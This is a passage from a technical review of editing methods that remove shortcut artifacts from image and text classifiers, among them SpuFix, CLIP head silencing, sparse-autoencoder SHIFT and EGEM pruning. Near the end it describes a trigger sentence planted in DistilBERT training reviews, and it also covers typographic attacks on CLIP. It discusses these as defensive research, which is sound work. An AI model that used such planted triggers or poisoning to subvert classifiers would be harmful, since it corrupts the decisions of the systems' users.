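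| Prediction and groups | Gap before | Gap after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital, marital status | 0.10 | 0.00 | 76 | 73 |
| Bank deposit, age | 0.18 | 0.02 | 86 | 84 |
| Death in hospital, insurance type | −0.19 | 0.00 | 75 | 69 |
| Death in hospital, age | −0.28 | 0.00 | 76 | 69 |
| Income, sex | −0.32 | −0.04 | 82 | 56 |

Closing the largest gap reduced performance by far the most, leaving the income classifier barely better than guessing. Some of the loss is unavoidable because the groups do differ in income or mortality. When the researchers closed the gap in sensitivity, which is the better analogue for an artifact, the income classifier lost only four points. But that gap started at just 0.14, compared with the 0.695 gap that the colour patches caused. In further tests on synthetic data, when the initial gap was large, pruning either lowered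 accuracy considerably or left the gap open. The researchers suggest retraining or changing the predictions directly in such cases.

The X-ray experiments used VGG-16 and ResNet-18 networks trained on MIMIC-CXR, which covers 65,379 patients, and repeated each test on 20 splits of the data. When the task was to detect an enlarged cardiomediastinum, the central part of the chest, sensitivity differed mildly between men and women, and pruning was among the best methods. For pneumonia, the gap between white and Hispanic patients was larger, and pruning left it far from zero. Pruning did not lower accuracy on either task. The only method that closed the pneumonia gap adjusts predictions according to each patient's recorded ethnicity.

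Unlike an artifact such as a band-aid, a patient's sex or ethnicity can affect the whole image, so there may be no small set of units to remove. The method also treats each position in a convolutional channel as a separate unit, which might suit a watermark in a fixed corner but not an object that can appear anywhere. Pruning might work better for artifacts than these results suggest if it removed whole channels and used a better score.

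### When units mix the artifact with other features

Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, tested whether an artifact can be removed effectively by selecting individual units. They used three pretrained networks and the Waterbirds dataset, where the background is the artifact. They scored each unit by the average influence of bird pixels on it minus the average influence of background pixels. They then kept only the units with the highest scores and trained a new linear classifier on them, using the biased training images.

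To check whether the units themselves were special, they also repeated the selection after randomly rotating the activations so that each new coordinate mixed all the units. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Units kept | All units | Best units | Best coordinates after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 100 of 2,048 | 60.2 | 67.7 | 55.8 (300 kept) |
| RegNetY | 350 of 7,392 | 83.5 | 88.0 | 85.6 |
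| DINOv2 | 100 | 88.5 | 79.8 | 76.6 |
| DINOv2 | 700 | 88.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |

For ResNet-50, dropping the background-sensitive units raised worst-group accuracy by 7.5 points and overall accuracy from 83.1% to 88.0%. Dropping rotated coordinates instead did much worse, so the background was concentrated in certain units. RegNetY, another convolutional network, also improved, but about half of its gain remained after the rotation, which suggests that part of the gain came from giving the classifier fewer features to fit.

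Pruning did not improve DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. Keeping only its 100 best units lowered performance by almost nine points, and keeping 700, most of them, made no difference. Its units had similar scores, so few were clearly about the bird or the background.

The bird and background information could still be separated. Darbinyan and colleagues trained a linear transformation to split the activations into parts for the bird, the background and everything else. A classifier that used only the bird part reached 93.5% accuracy in the worst group with DINOv2 and 78.7% with ResNet-50. Training the transformation required background labels for the images.

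Pruning works poorly when an artifact's effect is spread across many units. Suppose an artifact shifts all $m$ units of a layer by the same amount. Zeroing $k$ of them leaves a fraction $\sqrt{1-k/m}$ of the shift's length. In a layer with 512 units, zeroing 20 leaves 98% of the length, and halving it requires zeroing 384, which also removes all other information in those units. Projecting out the direction of the shift removes the whole shift and only one of the 512 dimensions.

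Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, give some reason to expect that networks trained on the biased task itself use separate units for the spurious and valid features. In small networks trained on synthetic data, one group of units learned the spurious feature and another learned the valid one. The first group largely continued to encode the spurious feature even after the network had learned the valid one, at least when the spurious correlation was strong. For image tasks, they refitted the last layer once to predict the label and once to predict the spurious feature, and found that few units had large weights in both.

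The image result is weaker evidence than it seems because, as the two-unit example showed, a classifier can give weight to a unit that helps detect a feature even if the feature doesn't change that unit. Qiu and colleagues also note that the two features are completely separate in their synthetic data but may not be in real images. Their experiments still help explain why refitting the last layer on balanced data works. Refitting lowers the weights on the spurious units, which is similar to partially pruning them.

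Zeroing units can't remove a shortcut from a model that has no hidden units. Kauffmann and colleagues examined one such model, which detects manufacturing defects by measuring how far a photograph's pixels are from those of its nearest defect-free examples. It relied partly on fine detail in the background. When they switched to a smoother method of resizing the photographs, the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring the input removed the unwanted detail and raised the detector's F1 score on the smoother images from 0.80 to 0.93.

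## Removing class components, attention heads and sparse features

Zeroing units works poorly when many units encode the artifact and each also encodes valid evidence. Other methods rewrite the activation as a sum of components that better separate the artifact from the valid evidence, then remove the components that carry the artifact. These components can come from a statistical analysis of one class, from the network's own architecture, or from a second network trained to find them.

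### Principal components of one class

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, introduced SpuFix, which edits the score of one class at a time. Let $\phi(x)$ be the activation of the last hidden layer and $w_k$ the output weights of class $k$. Multiplying them entry by entry gives $\psi_k(x)$, which lists how much each unit contributes to the logit of class $k$. Principal component analysis of $\psi_k$ over the training images of that class then finds perpendicular directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ along which these contributions vary most. Component $l$ adds

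$$\alpha_l(x)=(\mathbf 1^\top v_l)\;v_l^\top\big(\psi_k(x)-\bar\psi_k\big)$$

to the logit, where $\bar\psi_k$ is the class average and $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. The logit equals the sum of all these terms plus a constant. SpuFix subtracts the positive contributions of the set $S_k$ of components that people have labelled as spurious:

$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x)=f_k(x)-\sum_{l\in S_k}\max\big(\alpha_l(x),0\big).$$

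For each ImageNet class, a person looked at ten components, each shown with the five training images that expressed it most strongly and an image generated from plain grey to maximise it. The person marked a component as spurious if these pictures consistently showed something other than the class object, such as a bird feeder for hummingbirds. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. A second person checked the marked components, and 322 in 233 classes remained. The network was a ResNet-50 trained to resist small adversarial changes to the pixels, because maximising a component in an ordinary network produces meaningless noise.

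Since the edit changes only one class's score, it can remove a feature from one class and leave it available to another. For example, ImageNet classifiers treat a jet of water as evidence for a fireboat and misclassify many fountains. SpuFix lowers the "fireboat" score of these pictures but not their "fountain" score. But if a band-aid both raises the score for a mole and lowers the score for melanoma, correcting the mole class still leaves the melanoma score too low.

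SpuFix also leaves some of the artifact's positive effect in place. Suppose an artifact adds 3.2 to the logit, appears in a quarter of the class's training images, and has its own component. The average contribution is 0.8, so $\alpha$ is 2.4 for images with the artifact and −0.8 for the others. SpuFix subtracts 2.4 from the first group and nothing from the second, which leaves an advantage of 0.8. In general, the fraction of the effect that remains equals the share of the class's training images that have the artifact, so an artifact in nearly every image would keep almost all of its effect. For hummingbirds the share is modest, since about 15% of the images show the feeder and another 15% show part of it.

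The labelled components also carry over to other ImageNet networks without further labelling. If $\tilde\psi_k$ contains the new network's contributions, the matching direction is

$$b_l\ \propto\ \sum_{s}\big(\tilde\psi_k(x_s)-\bar{\tilde\psi}_k\big)\,\alpha_l(x_s),$$

where the sum runs over the training images of class $k$. This is the pattern-CAV formula with the old network's $\alpha_l$ in place of a yes-or-no label. When a class has several spurious components, their directions may overlap, and the method separates them with the same kind of inverse matrix as joint P-ClArC.

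### Testing SpuFix on images without the class object

To test the edit, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 photographs for each of 100 spurious features. Each photograph shows the feature but not the class object, such as a feeder with no hummingbird. They then measured how well the predicted class probability separates these photographs from ImageNet test images of the class. The table reports this separation as an area under the curve (AUC), before and after the edit.

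| Network | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 used for labelling | 57.4 → 56.8 | 0.630 → 0.763 |
| Another robust ResNet-50 | 57.9 → 57.2 | 0.651 → 0.764 |
| ResNet-101 | 82.8 → 82.8 | 0.748 → 0.795 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1 → 87.1 | 0.882 → 0.907 |
| ViT-B | 81.1 → 81.1 | 0.850 → 0.859 |
| ViT-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 86.0 → 85.9 | 0.917 → 0.925 |

The robust networks improved most. In the first one, the AUC for bookshops rose from 0.332 to 0.932. The original value is worse than guessing, so storefronts without a bookshop usually received a higher "bookshop" probability than real bookshops did. The second robust network gained nearly as much, so the transfer step itself seems to work well. Ordinary networks may have gained less because they encode the same artifacts in a less separable way. For ViT-B, pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21k improved the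 AUC far more than SpuFix did.

Accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points in the other networks tested. Part of the robust network's loss came from removing evidence that it should not have used. For example, some test images of hockey pucks are cropped so that the puck is missing, and the network had recognised the class from the surroundings.

The test favours SpuFix somewhat, because the researchers found the photographs by searching for high values of the same $\alpha_l$ that the edit subtracts. They therefore also gathered 30 images of bird feeders, canals with buildings, and US flags without filtering by $\alpha_l$. The robust network assigned 21 of them to the associated class (hummingbird, gondola or flagpole) before the edit and 7 after it. The sample is small, but the change is too large to be an effect of the search method alone.

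### Silencing CLIP's location heads

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and represents each patch, plus one extra "class token", as a vector. Attention heads, several per layer, copy information between these vectors. (They are unrelated to the model head.) Each head adds its output to the class token, so CLIP's final image representation is a sum,

$$M(I)=\sum_{l,h}c_{l,h}(I)+\text{other terms},$$

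where $c_{l,h}$ is the direct contribution of head $h$ in layer $l$. CLIP classifies an image by comparing $M(I)$ with the representations of captions such as "a photo of a land bird". Each head's contribution lies in the same space as the captions, which makes it possible to describe the head in words.

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, labelled attention heads using a pool of 3,498 text descriptions, written mostly by ChatGPT. Their algorithm, TextSpan, picks the description whose direction captures the most variation in a head's outputs, projects that direction out of the outputs and the remaining descriptions, and repeats. For one head in a large CLIP model, the first descriptions it picked were "Urban park greenery", "cozy home interior" and "Urban subway station". Other heads specialised in colours, shapes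 or the number of objects, although many had no clear role.

The researchers then used the descriptions to pick out the heads related to places, and replaced those heads' direct contributions with their averages. They tested the edit on Waterbirds without any training. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after the edit.

| Group | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water bird on water | 86.1 → 80.5 | 93.1 → 92.1 | 69.8 → 62.3 |
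| Water bird on land | 63.5 → 81.6 | 66.2 → 77.8 | 37.2 → 43.3 |
| Land bird on water | 45.6 → 57.5 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 71.0 → 87.9 |
| Land bird on land | 96.1 → 94.3 | 94.8 → 94.9 | 96.4 → 98.0 |
| All images | 76.7 → 83.8 | 73.1 → 84.2 | 77.0 → 84.1 |

Worst-group accuracy rose by 25 points in ViT-L but by only 6 in ViT-H. As a control, the researchers silenced ten random heads and kept the best of five attempts. This raised ViT-L's worst-group accuracy to 57.7%, so perhaps up to ten of the 25 points don't depend on choosing the right heads.

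After the edit, ViT-B's accuracy on land birds is still 37 points higher on land backgrounds than on water, down from about 50. This may be because the edit removes only what the chosen heads write directly into the final representation. Later layers have already used those heads' outputs, and other heads may also carry some of the background. On Waterbirds, *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) also sorts heads into those that represent the bird and those that represent the background, and the text descriptions of each group match its intended feature.

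### Silencing the heads that read text

A note with the word "tiger" can make CLIP classify another animal as a tiger. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced this error to a small number of attention heads. They added words to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and scored each head by how much of its attention to image patches fell on the words. In the smallest model, the highest-scoring head also responded to watermarks and copyright tags in ordinary ImageNet pictures.

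Their selection procedure resembles the one for pruning units. It goes through the heads from the highest score down and tries setting each one's contribution to the class token to zero. A head stays silenced if this improves accuracy on images with misleading text. The search ends when accuracy on clean images has dropped by one point, or after ten heads in a row have brought no improvement. Across five model sizes it silenced between 4.5% and 10.1% of the heads. For ViT-L that meant 29 of 288, with these results in per cent:

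| Test | Unedited | Heads silenced | Text blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100, clean | 79.8 | 79.5 | 79.5 |
| ImageNet-100, false label added | 51.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 |
| Objects with handwritten notes | 54.4 | 71.0 | — |
| Reading words, small vocabulary | 65.8 | 35.5 | — |

The handwritten notes come from a separate dataset, so the heads respond to more than the printed fonts used to select them. The edit's main drawback is that it makes the model 8 to 30 points worse at reading, depending on the model and the vocabulary, and this drop does not appear in the clean accuracy.

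The last column shows a simpler defence, which finds text with a separate detector and blurs it before the image reaches CLIP. Blurring worked better than silencing heads in all five models and barely changed accuracy on clean images. Hufe and colleagues reply that blurring takes extra computation for every image, whereas silencing heads takes none once the heads are known. That matters for a large service, but blurring would be the better choice for many other users.

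Silencing the text heads also helped a version of CLIP adapted to skin lesions. Adding misleading text to ISIC 2019 images lowered its accuracy at telling benign from malignant lesions from 77.8% to 55.2%. Silencing the heads raised this to 70.9%, and accuracy on the original images was 77.5%. The edit protects only the class token, so a system that also uses CLIP's patch vectors, as some chatbots do, could still receive the text.

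A later method finds such heads without labels. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) reports that scrambled letters activate largely the same heads as real words, so the heads seem to respond more to the look of writing than to its meaning. Changing the wording should therefore help an attacker little. The paper does not test handwriting, heavy distortion or very faint text, nor does it measure how much of the model's ability to read legitimate text is lost.

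### Sparse autoencoders

Heads are still coarse components, and most networks have only a few hundred of them. A sparse autoencoder splits activations much more finely. It is a small network trained to rebuild an activation $a$ from a large dictionary of directions, of which it may use only a few at a time:

$$a=\underbrace{b+\sum_j f_j(a)\,v_j}_{\hat a}+\varepsilon(a).$$

Each $v_j$ is a feature, a direction that the autoencoder has learned, and $f_j(a)$ is the feature's strength, which is zero for most inputs. The last term is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the dictionary doesn't capture. To remove an artifact, developers set $f_j$ to zero for the features that represent it. Inputs that don't activate these features stay unchanged, so the edit is conditional, somewhat like R-ClArC.

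Developers can either keep the error term or drop it. Suppose a layer has three units, the first carrying a band-aid and the other two the lesion, and its activation is $(4, 1, 0.5)$. The autoencoder reconstructs it as $(3.4, 0.8, 0)$, with a band-aid feature of strength 3.4 along the first unit. Removing this feature gives

| Error term | Edited activation |
|---|---|
| Dropped | (0, 0.8, 0) |
| Kept | (0.6, 1, 0.5) |

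Dropping the error removes the band-aid's signal completely, but it also damages the evidence about the lesion in every input, including those without a band-aid. Keeping the error preserves that evidence but leaves 15% of the band-aid's signal.

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, measured how much CLIP's loss rises when the autoencoder's reconstruction error is dropped. For one middle layer, an autoencoder with about 406 active features per patch explained 77% of the variance and raised the loss from 3.409 to 3.481. Another, with about 1,975 active features, explained 98% and raised the loss by 0.004. In an early layer, the sparser kind raised the loss by 1.1. Fewer active features usually make each one easier to interpret, so there is a trade-off between understanding the edit and preserving accuracy.

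*Beyond Interpretability* (2025) presents two ways to edit CLIP's class token activation, either replacing it with its reconstruction or adding a steering change. Steering improved a larger CLIP model's accuracy on all three datasets tested, but it was meant to improve classification in general, not to remove an artifact.

### SHIFT and the profession classifier

Every projection in the earlier sections fails if the artifact appears in all examples of one class and in no others. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, found a way around this that uses human judgement instead of extra labels. Their method, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), has four steps:

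1. Find the autoencoder features that most affect the classifier's output on its training data.
2. Have a person inspect each feature and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, fine-tune the edited classifier on the same training data.

Step 1 scores a feature by estimating how much the loss $m$ would change if the feature were set to zero. The simplest estimate is $-f_j\,\partial m/\partial f_j$. Marks and colleagues used a more accurate version that averages the derivative over ten values between $f_j$ and zero.

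The test of SHIFT used Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies, and a linear classifier on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the labels alone could not separate profession from gender. Step 1 found 67 features. A person read texts that activated each feature, looked at which words it made more likely, and judged 55 to be irrelevant, mostly because they concerned gender. The test data had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Gender accuracy is how often the output matches the person's gender instead of the profession, so 50% is ideal.

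| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT, without fine-tuning | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, with fine-tuning | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Choosing features by human judgement worked at least as well as choosing them with gender labels. Fine-tuning on the biased data did not bring the shortcut back, presumably because the classifier no longer had access to the gender features. The separation of gender from profession must have come from the autoencoders, which had learned their features from general text where men and women have many professions, and from the person, who knew which features mattered. An artifact that is rare in the autoencoder's training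 data might not get its own feature.

The comparison with neurons is less conclusive, because information about gender is probably spread over more neurons than features, so removing 55 of each isn't quite a fair test. But a person could not have chosen which neurons to remove anyway, since almost none were interpretable.

### Benchmarks built on SHIFT

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into an automatic test of autoencoders. A language model replaces the human judge, or a classifier trained on gender labels selects the features directly. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieves:

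$$S=\frac{A_{\text{edited}}-A_{\text{unedited}}}{A_{\text{balanced}}-A_{\text{unedited}}},$$

where $A_{\text{balanced}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the desired concept. For the original experiment without fine-tuning, this gives $(88.5-61.9)/(93.0-61.9)\approx0.86$.

The original experiment used autoencoders throughout the network. Karvonen and colleagues got 90% accuracy with a single autoencoder that keeps a fixed number of features active, compared with 88% for the many older autoencoders. Using only one means the method takes much less compute to apply.

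The score measures how well an autoencoder separates two concepts, whichever of them is unwanted, so a high score does not always mean that an edit has removed a bias. In Gemma-2-2B, a larger language model, the classifier trained on male professors and female nurses relied more on profession than on gender. The researchers therefore reversed the test and removed profession to improve gender classification, which rose from 64% to 83%.

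They proposed a second test, for data without correlated labels, that removes the features for one class and checks whether only that class's classifier gets worse. Without the language model as judge, an untrained autoencoder did fairly well on this test, so the score needs to be compared with such a baseline.

*SAEBench* (2025) includes the SHIFT-based test in a larger set of benchmarks, and *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses it to evaluate combinations of autoencoders. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports that an autoencoder specialised for the subject raises worst-group accuracy on the biographies from 76.0% to 88.5%. Some of that gain may come from the selection, which used gender labels. The 76.0% equals the result Marks and colleagues got from human judgement.

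### Sparse features in vision models

Joseph and colleagues applied the idea to CLIP, using autoencoders with 49,152 features for 768-dimensional activations. The artifact was the background in Waterbirds and blond hair in CelebA, where the task was to classify gender. They removed features whose average strength was higher on images with the artifact than on those without it, if the difference exceeded a threshold tuned on validation images. A strict version required accuracy to improve both overall and in the worst group, while a relaxed version let other groups lose up to four points. The table gives the best worst-group accuracy across all layers.

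| Dataset | Unedited | Strict | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 22.4 | 24.6 | 36.6 |
| CelebA | 77.8 | 81.1 | 86.7 |

The strict gains are very small. The CelebA percentages are consistent with a worst group of 180 images, in which case 3.3 points is six images. Joseph and colleagues also used test results to pick the best of about a dozen layers and several autoencoders, which tends to produce some gain by itself. Removing random features almost never changed the worst group by more than an image or two, which supports the relaxed results. Such small changes also suggest that the researchers kept the error term, since dropping it would probably have changed some predictions.

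Results were better for misleading text. Removing 495 features in the last layer raised accuracy on three sets of attacked images from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%. It lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. An earlier defence, which adds a learned prefix to the class names and leaves the image model unchanged, did about equally well. Combining the two raised accuracy on the third set to 88%.

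Removing an artifact may require removing many features, because the autoencoder may have split the artifact among them. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, in a classifier of aircraft types, removing any one of eight selected features changed no predictions once the effect of reconstruction was accounted for. The features responded to relevant parts of the image, but the classifier's evidence was spread over several features and positions. Finding one feature that responds to band-aids would therefore not be enough to edit them out of a classifier.

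### What each edit needs

| Edit | Needed besides the model | Who or what selects | Reported cost on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpuFix | Class labels | A person, ten components per class | 0.6–0.7 points in robust networks, at most 0.4 in others |
| CLIP location heads | Text descriptions | A person reading them | 1 to 7.5 points for water birds on water; overall accuracy rose |
| CLIP text heads | Images with added text, class labels | Attention scores and accuracy | Up to 1.7 points; 8 to 30 in reading words |
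| SHIFT | Autoencoders, class labels | A person, 67 features | 4.5 points below a classifier trained on balanced data |
| CLIP sparse features | Autoencoder, artifact labels | Difference in average strength | 0.7 points on ImageNet for text features |

SpuFix is the easiest of these methods to try on an ordinary convolutional classifier, because it needs only the last layer and about an hour of labelling for a few dozen classes. It suits artifacts that appear in a minority of a class's images and raise that class's score. Editing attention heads requires a transformer, and describing the heads in words requires a model like CLIP that places images and text in the same space.

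Training an autoencoder takes the most work, though it is unnecessary if someone has already published one for the model. An autoencoder makes the most sense when the artifact and the class always occur together, because SHIFT is the only one of these edits that researchers have tested in that situation. That test used short texts and a small language model, and results for images so far are much weaker.

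## Pruning when the artifact is not known

All the edits described so far need someone to recognise the artifact, whether from example images, a text description or the units that respond to it. A hospital that downloads a skin-lesion classifier may have only the finished network and a few hundred photographs of its own, none of which shows a coloured patch. The predictions on these photographs are correct, and the heatmaps highlight the lesions. The model may still classify a melanoma as benign when a patch appears beside it, but the hospital has no examples from which to compute a CAV.

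Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, propose explanation-guided exposure minimization (EGEM), which weakens the units that clean data barely activates. If an artifact never appears in the clean data, the units that respond only to it stay inactive, so a hidden shortcut probably relies on inactive units.

### Deriving the scaling factors

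Let $a_i$ be the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ its weight to unit $j$ in the next layer. Several attribution methods, including Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, give this connection a relevance score that is a product of $a_i$, a function of $w_{ij}$, and a factor $d_j$ for how strongly the output depends on unit $j$. In the simplest case the score is $a_iw_{ij}d_j$, and $d_j$ is a derivative. EGEM looks for new weights that minimise

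$$\sum_{ij}\mathbb E\Big[\big(a_iw_{ij}d_j-a_iw_{ij}^{\text{old}}d_j\big)^2+\lambda\,(w_{ij}d_j)^2\Big],$$

averaged over the clean data. The first term keeps the relevance scores close to their old values. The second penalises how strongly the output would respond if unit $i$ became active. It doesn't contain $a_i$, so it also applies to units that are silent on every clean image.

EGEM treats $d_j$ as fixed, so each weight appears in only one term of the sum. Setting the derivative with respect to $w_{ij}$ to zero gives

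$$w_{ij}=\frac{\mathbb E[a_i^2d_j^2]}{\mathbb E[a_i^2d_j^2]+\lambda\,\mathbb E[d_j^2]}\;w_{ij}^{\text{old}}.$$

If $a_i$ and $d_j$ are independent, $\mathbb E[d_j^2]$ cancels, and all the weights leaving unit $i$ shrink by the same factor:

$$c_i=\frac{\mathbb E[a_i^2]}{\mathbb E[a_i^2]+\lambda}.$$

The edit then multiplies each activation by its $c_i$ and requires no training. In a convolutional layer, all positions in a channel share one factor.

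The final formula contains no relevance scores, despite the method's name. The user needs explanations only beforehand, to check which images the model classifies correctly for good reasons.

### One active unit and one silent unit

In the earlier two-unit example, unit 1 responds to the artifact, unit 2 responds to valid evidence, and the head has weights $(0.8, 1)$. Suppose that on clean data unit 1 is always 0 and unit 2 is 1 half the time and −1 the other half. Their average squared activations are 0 and 1, so with $\lambda=0.25$ the factors are $c_1=0$ and $c_2=0.8$.

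| Input | Activation | Logit before | Logit after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean positive | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.8 |
| Clean negative | (0, −1) | −1 | −0.8 |
| Negative with artifact | (3, −1) | 1.4 | −0.8 |

The edit corrects the last prediction without using information about the artifact. It also weakens the valid evidence by a fifth, which can change predictions near the decision boundary.

Real units rarely have exactly zero activation on all clean images. If unit 1 responds weakly to some of them and its mean squared activation is 0.05, $c_1$ rises to 0.17 and the logit of the last input becomes −0.4, which is still correct. With $\lambda=0.05$, however, $c_1$ is 0.5 and the logit is about 0.25, so the artifact again causes the input to be misclassified.

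### Pruning principal components

EGEM can't separate an artifact from valid evidence if both use the same units. Suppose clean activations are $(1,1)$ for positive inputs and $(-1,-1)$ for negative ones, the artifact adds $(2,-2)$, and the head uses only unit 1. A negative input with the artifact then has the activation $(1,-3)$ and a logit of 1, so the classifier labels it positive. Both units are equally active on clean data, so EGEM scales both by 0.8, which lowers the logit to 0.8 but leaves the prediction wrong.

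A variant called PCA-EGEM applies the same scaling to the principal components of the clean activations. With $\bar a$ as their average and $u_k$ as the components, the edit is

$$a\;\leftarrow\;\bar a+\sum_k c_k\,u_k\,h_k,\qquad h_k=u_k^\top(a-\bar a),\qquad c_k=\frac{\mathbb E[h_k^2]}{\mathbb E[h_k^2]+\lambda}.$$

In the example, clean activations vary only along $(1,1)$, with a variance of 2. The factor is 0.89 for this component and 0 for $(1,-1)$, the artifact's direction. The logit becomes −0.89, which is correct.

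PCA-EGEM treats a component with a factor of 0 the way P-ClArC treats a CAV. It therefore amounts to many partial projections, which are strongest along the directions where clean data varies least.

### Tests with hidden artifacts

Linhardt and colleagues tested both methods on networks whose training data contained an artifact:

| Task | Artifact | Share of the affected class with the artifact |
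|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Three pixels in the corner of 8s | 70% |
| ISIC 2019 | Coloured patch beside nevi | 1.5% |
| ImageNet, carton against crate, envelope or packet | Watermark and web address on cartons | 43.8% |
| ImageNet, mountain bike against tandem | Grey frame around mountain bikes | 2.8% |

They edited each network using 700 correctly classified clean images per class, repeating images when a class had too few. They then measured accuracy on clean test images and on copies with the artifact added to every image of every class.

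One baseline fine-tuned the whole network on the same clean images. Another, ridge regression, used the labels to learn new weights for the last layer. A third, RGEM, also changed only the last layer, fitting small weights to reproduce the original outputs.

On MNIST, the unedited network's accuracy was about 30% lower on the test set with the artifact than on the clean one. After pruning with any of the methods, accuracy on both sets was within 4% of the original clean accuracy, and with EGEM and PCA-EGEM it was almost the same on the two sets.

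No method fully removed the patch's effect on ISIC 2019. PCA-EGEM kept the clean accuracy and was the only method to raise poisoned accuracy by more than ten points. Fine-tuning improved clean accuracy but left poisoned accuracy almost unchanged. This is expected because the gradient for a weight is proportional to the activation it multiplies, so the outgoing weights of a unit that is silent on the clean images receive no gradient during fine-tuning.

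PCA-EGEM was the most robust method on two of the three carton tasks, while fine-tuning did better on cartons and envelopes. On mountain bikes, no method improved on the unedited network's poisoned accuracy. The grey frame had only a small effect there, and the edits probably did more harm than good.

RGEM is a more informative comparison than it first appears. Its solution for a linear output is

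$$w=(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\Sigma\,w^{\text{old}},\qquad \Sigma=\mathbb E[aa^\top],$$

which shrinks the weights along each principal direction just as PCA-EGEM would in the last layer, apart from the subtraction of the mean. PCA-EGEM's advantage over RGEM therefore probably comes from editing earlier layers as well. Linhardt and colleagues found that clean and poisoned images were easiest to tell apart near the input for both the skin patches and the grey frame.

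They also argue that EGEM can't introduce new shortcuts because it only reduces sensitivity. But reducing the sensitivity of individual connections can increase the sensitivity of the whole network to an artifact. Suppose an artifact raises the activations of two units equally and their weights are 0.8 and −0.8, so the effects cancel. If clean images activate only the first unit, EGEM silences the second, and the artifact begins to affect the output.

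How well pruning works also depends on the type of artifact. In further MNIST tests with 50 clean images per class, the artifact was blur, a colour shift or a missing lower part of the digit. PCA-EGEM did well in all three cases, but EGEM lowered accuracy in each. The corner pixels had strongly changed only a few units, which suits unit-by-unit pruning.

PCA-EGEM also worked on text. Linhardt and colleagues added the sentence "But that's just my unrefined opinion." to a quarter of the positive film reviews used to train DistilBERT, a small language model. They then edited the trained model using 2,000 reviews without the sentence.

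| Model | Original test reviews | Sentence added to every review |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 92.4% | 50.0% |
| PCA-EGEM | 90.1% | 88.8% |

The shortcut depended on how DistilBERT happens to split the word "unrefined". One of the pieces is "fine", and without that piece the model didn't learn the shortcut. This is the clearest result, but it covers only one model and one planted sentence.

### How much to prune

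A user who doesn't know the artifact can't measure how well an edit suppresses it, so they can't use poisoned accuracy to choose $\lambda$. Linhardt and colleagues use the strongest edit whose accuracy on clean validation images is at most 5% below the original. They suggest allowing a loss of between 1% and 5%, with lower values for small samples. The best value varies. On MNIST, allowing no loss would have removed the artifact without reducing accuracy, whereas allowing 5% reduced accuracy by about 4% on both test sets.

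The user doesn't have to choose a separate $\lambda$ for each layer. A single number $\alpha$ sets an upper limit on the average scaling factor in edited layer $l$ of $L$:

$$\tau_l=1-(1-\alpha)\,\frac{l-1}{L-1}.$$

With three layers and $\alpha=0.01$, the limits are 1, 0.505 and 0.01, so the first layer needs no pruning and the last loses almost everything that isn't prominent in the clean data. This may partly explain why the skin patches survived, since they were easiest to separate in the early layers, where this schedule prunes least.

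Linhardt and colleagues also varied the sample from 25 to 700 images per class. Even small samples usually raised poisoned accuracy, but they lowered clean accuracy more than larger samples did, because they didn't cover all the features the task needs. Fine-tuning needed more data than the other methods to suppress the artifact. On MNIST, it took over 200 images per class to reach 90% poisoned accuracy, while the other methods reached it with 25.

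PCA-EGEM's accuracy fell with larger samples on MNIST and on the carton-versus-envelope task, where the 5% rule pruned too much. A larger sample can also contain features that resemble the artifact, which keeps the artifact's components from being pruned.

### Rare evidence and contaminated data

EGEM can't distinguish an artifact from valid evidence that is rare in the user's data. Suppose a unit has the value 3 when some feature is present and 0 otherwise. If a share $p$ of the images contains the feature, the unit's factor is $9p/(9p+\lambda)$. With $\lambda=0.25$, this gives:

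| Share of the user's images with the feature | Scaling factor |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.26 |
| 10% | 0.78 |
| 50% | 0.95 |

These factors are the same whether the feature is a band-aid or a rare sign of melanoma. The case in the first row is a realistic risk with small samples, because a feature present in 1% of cases has a 78% chance of being absent from 25 random images and a 13% chance of being absent from 200.

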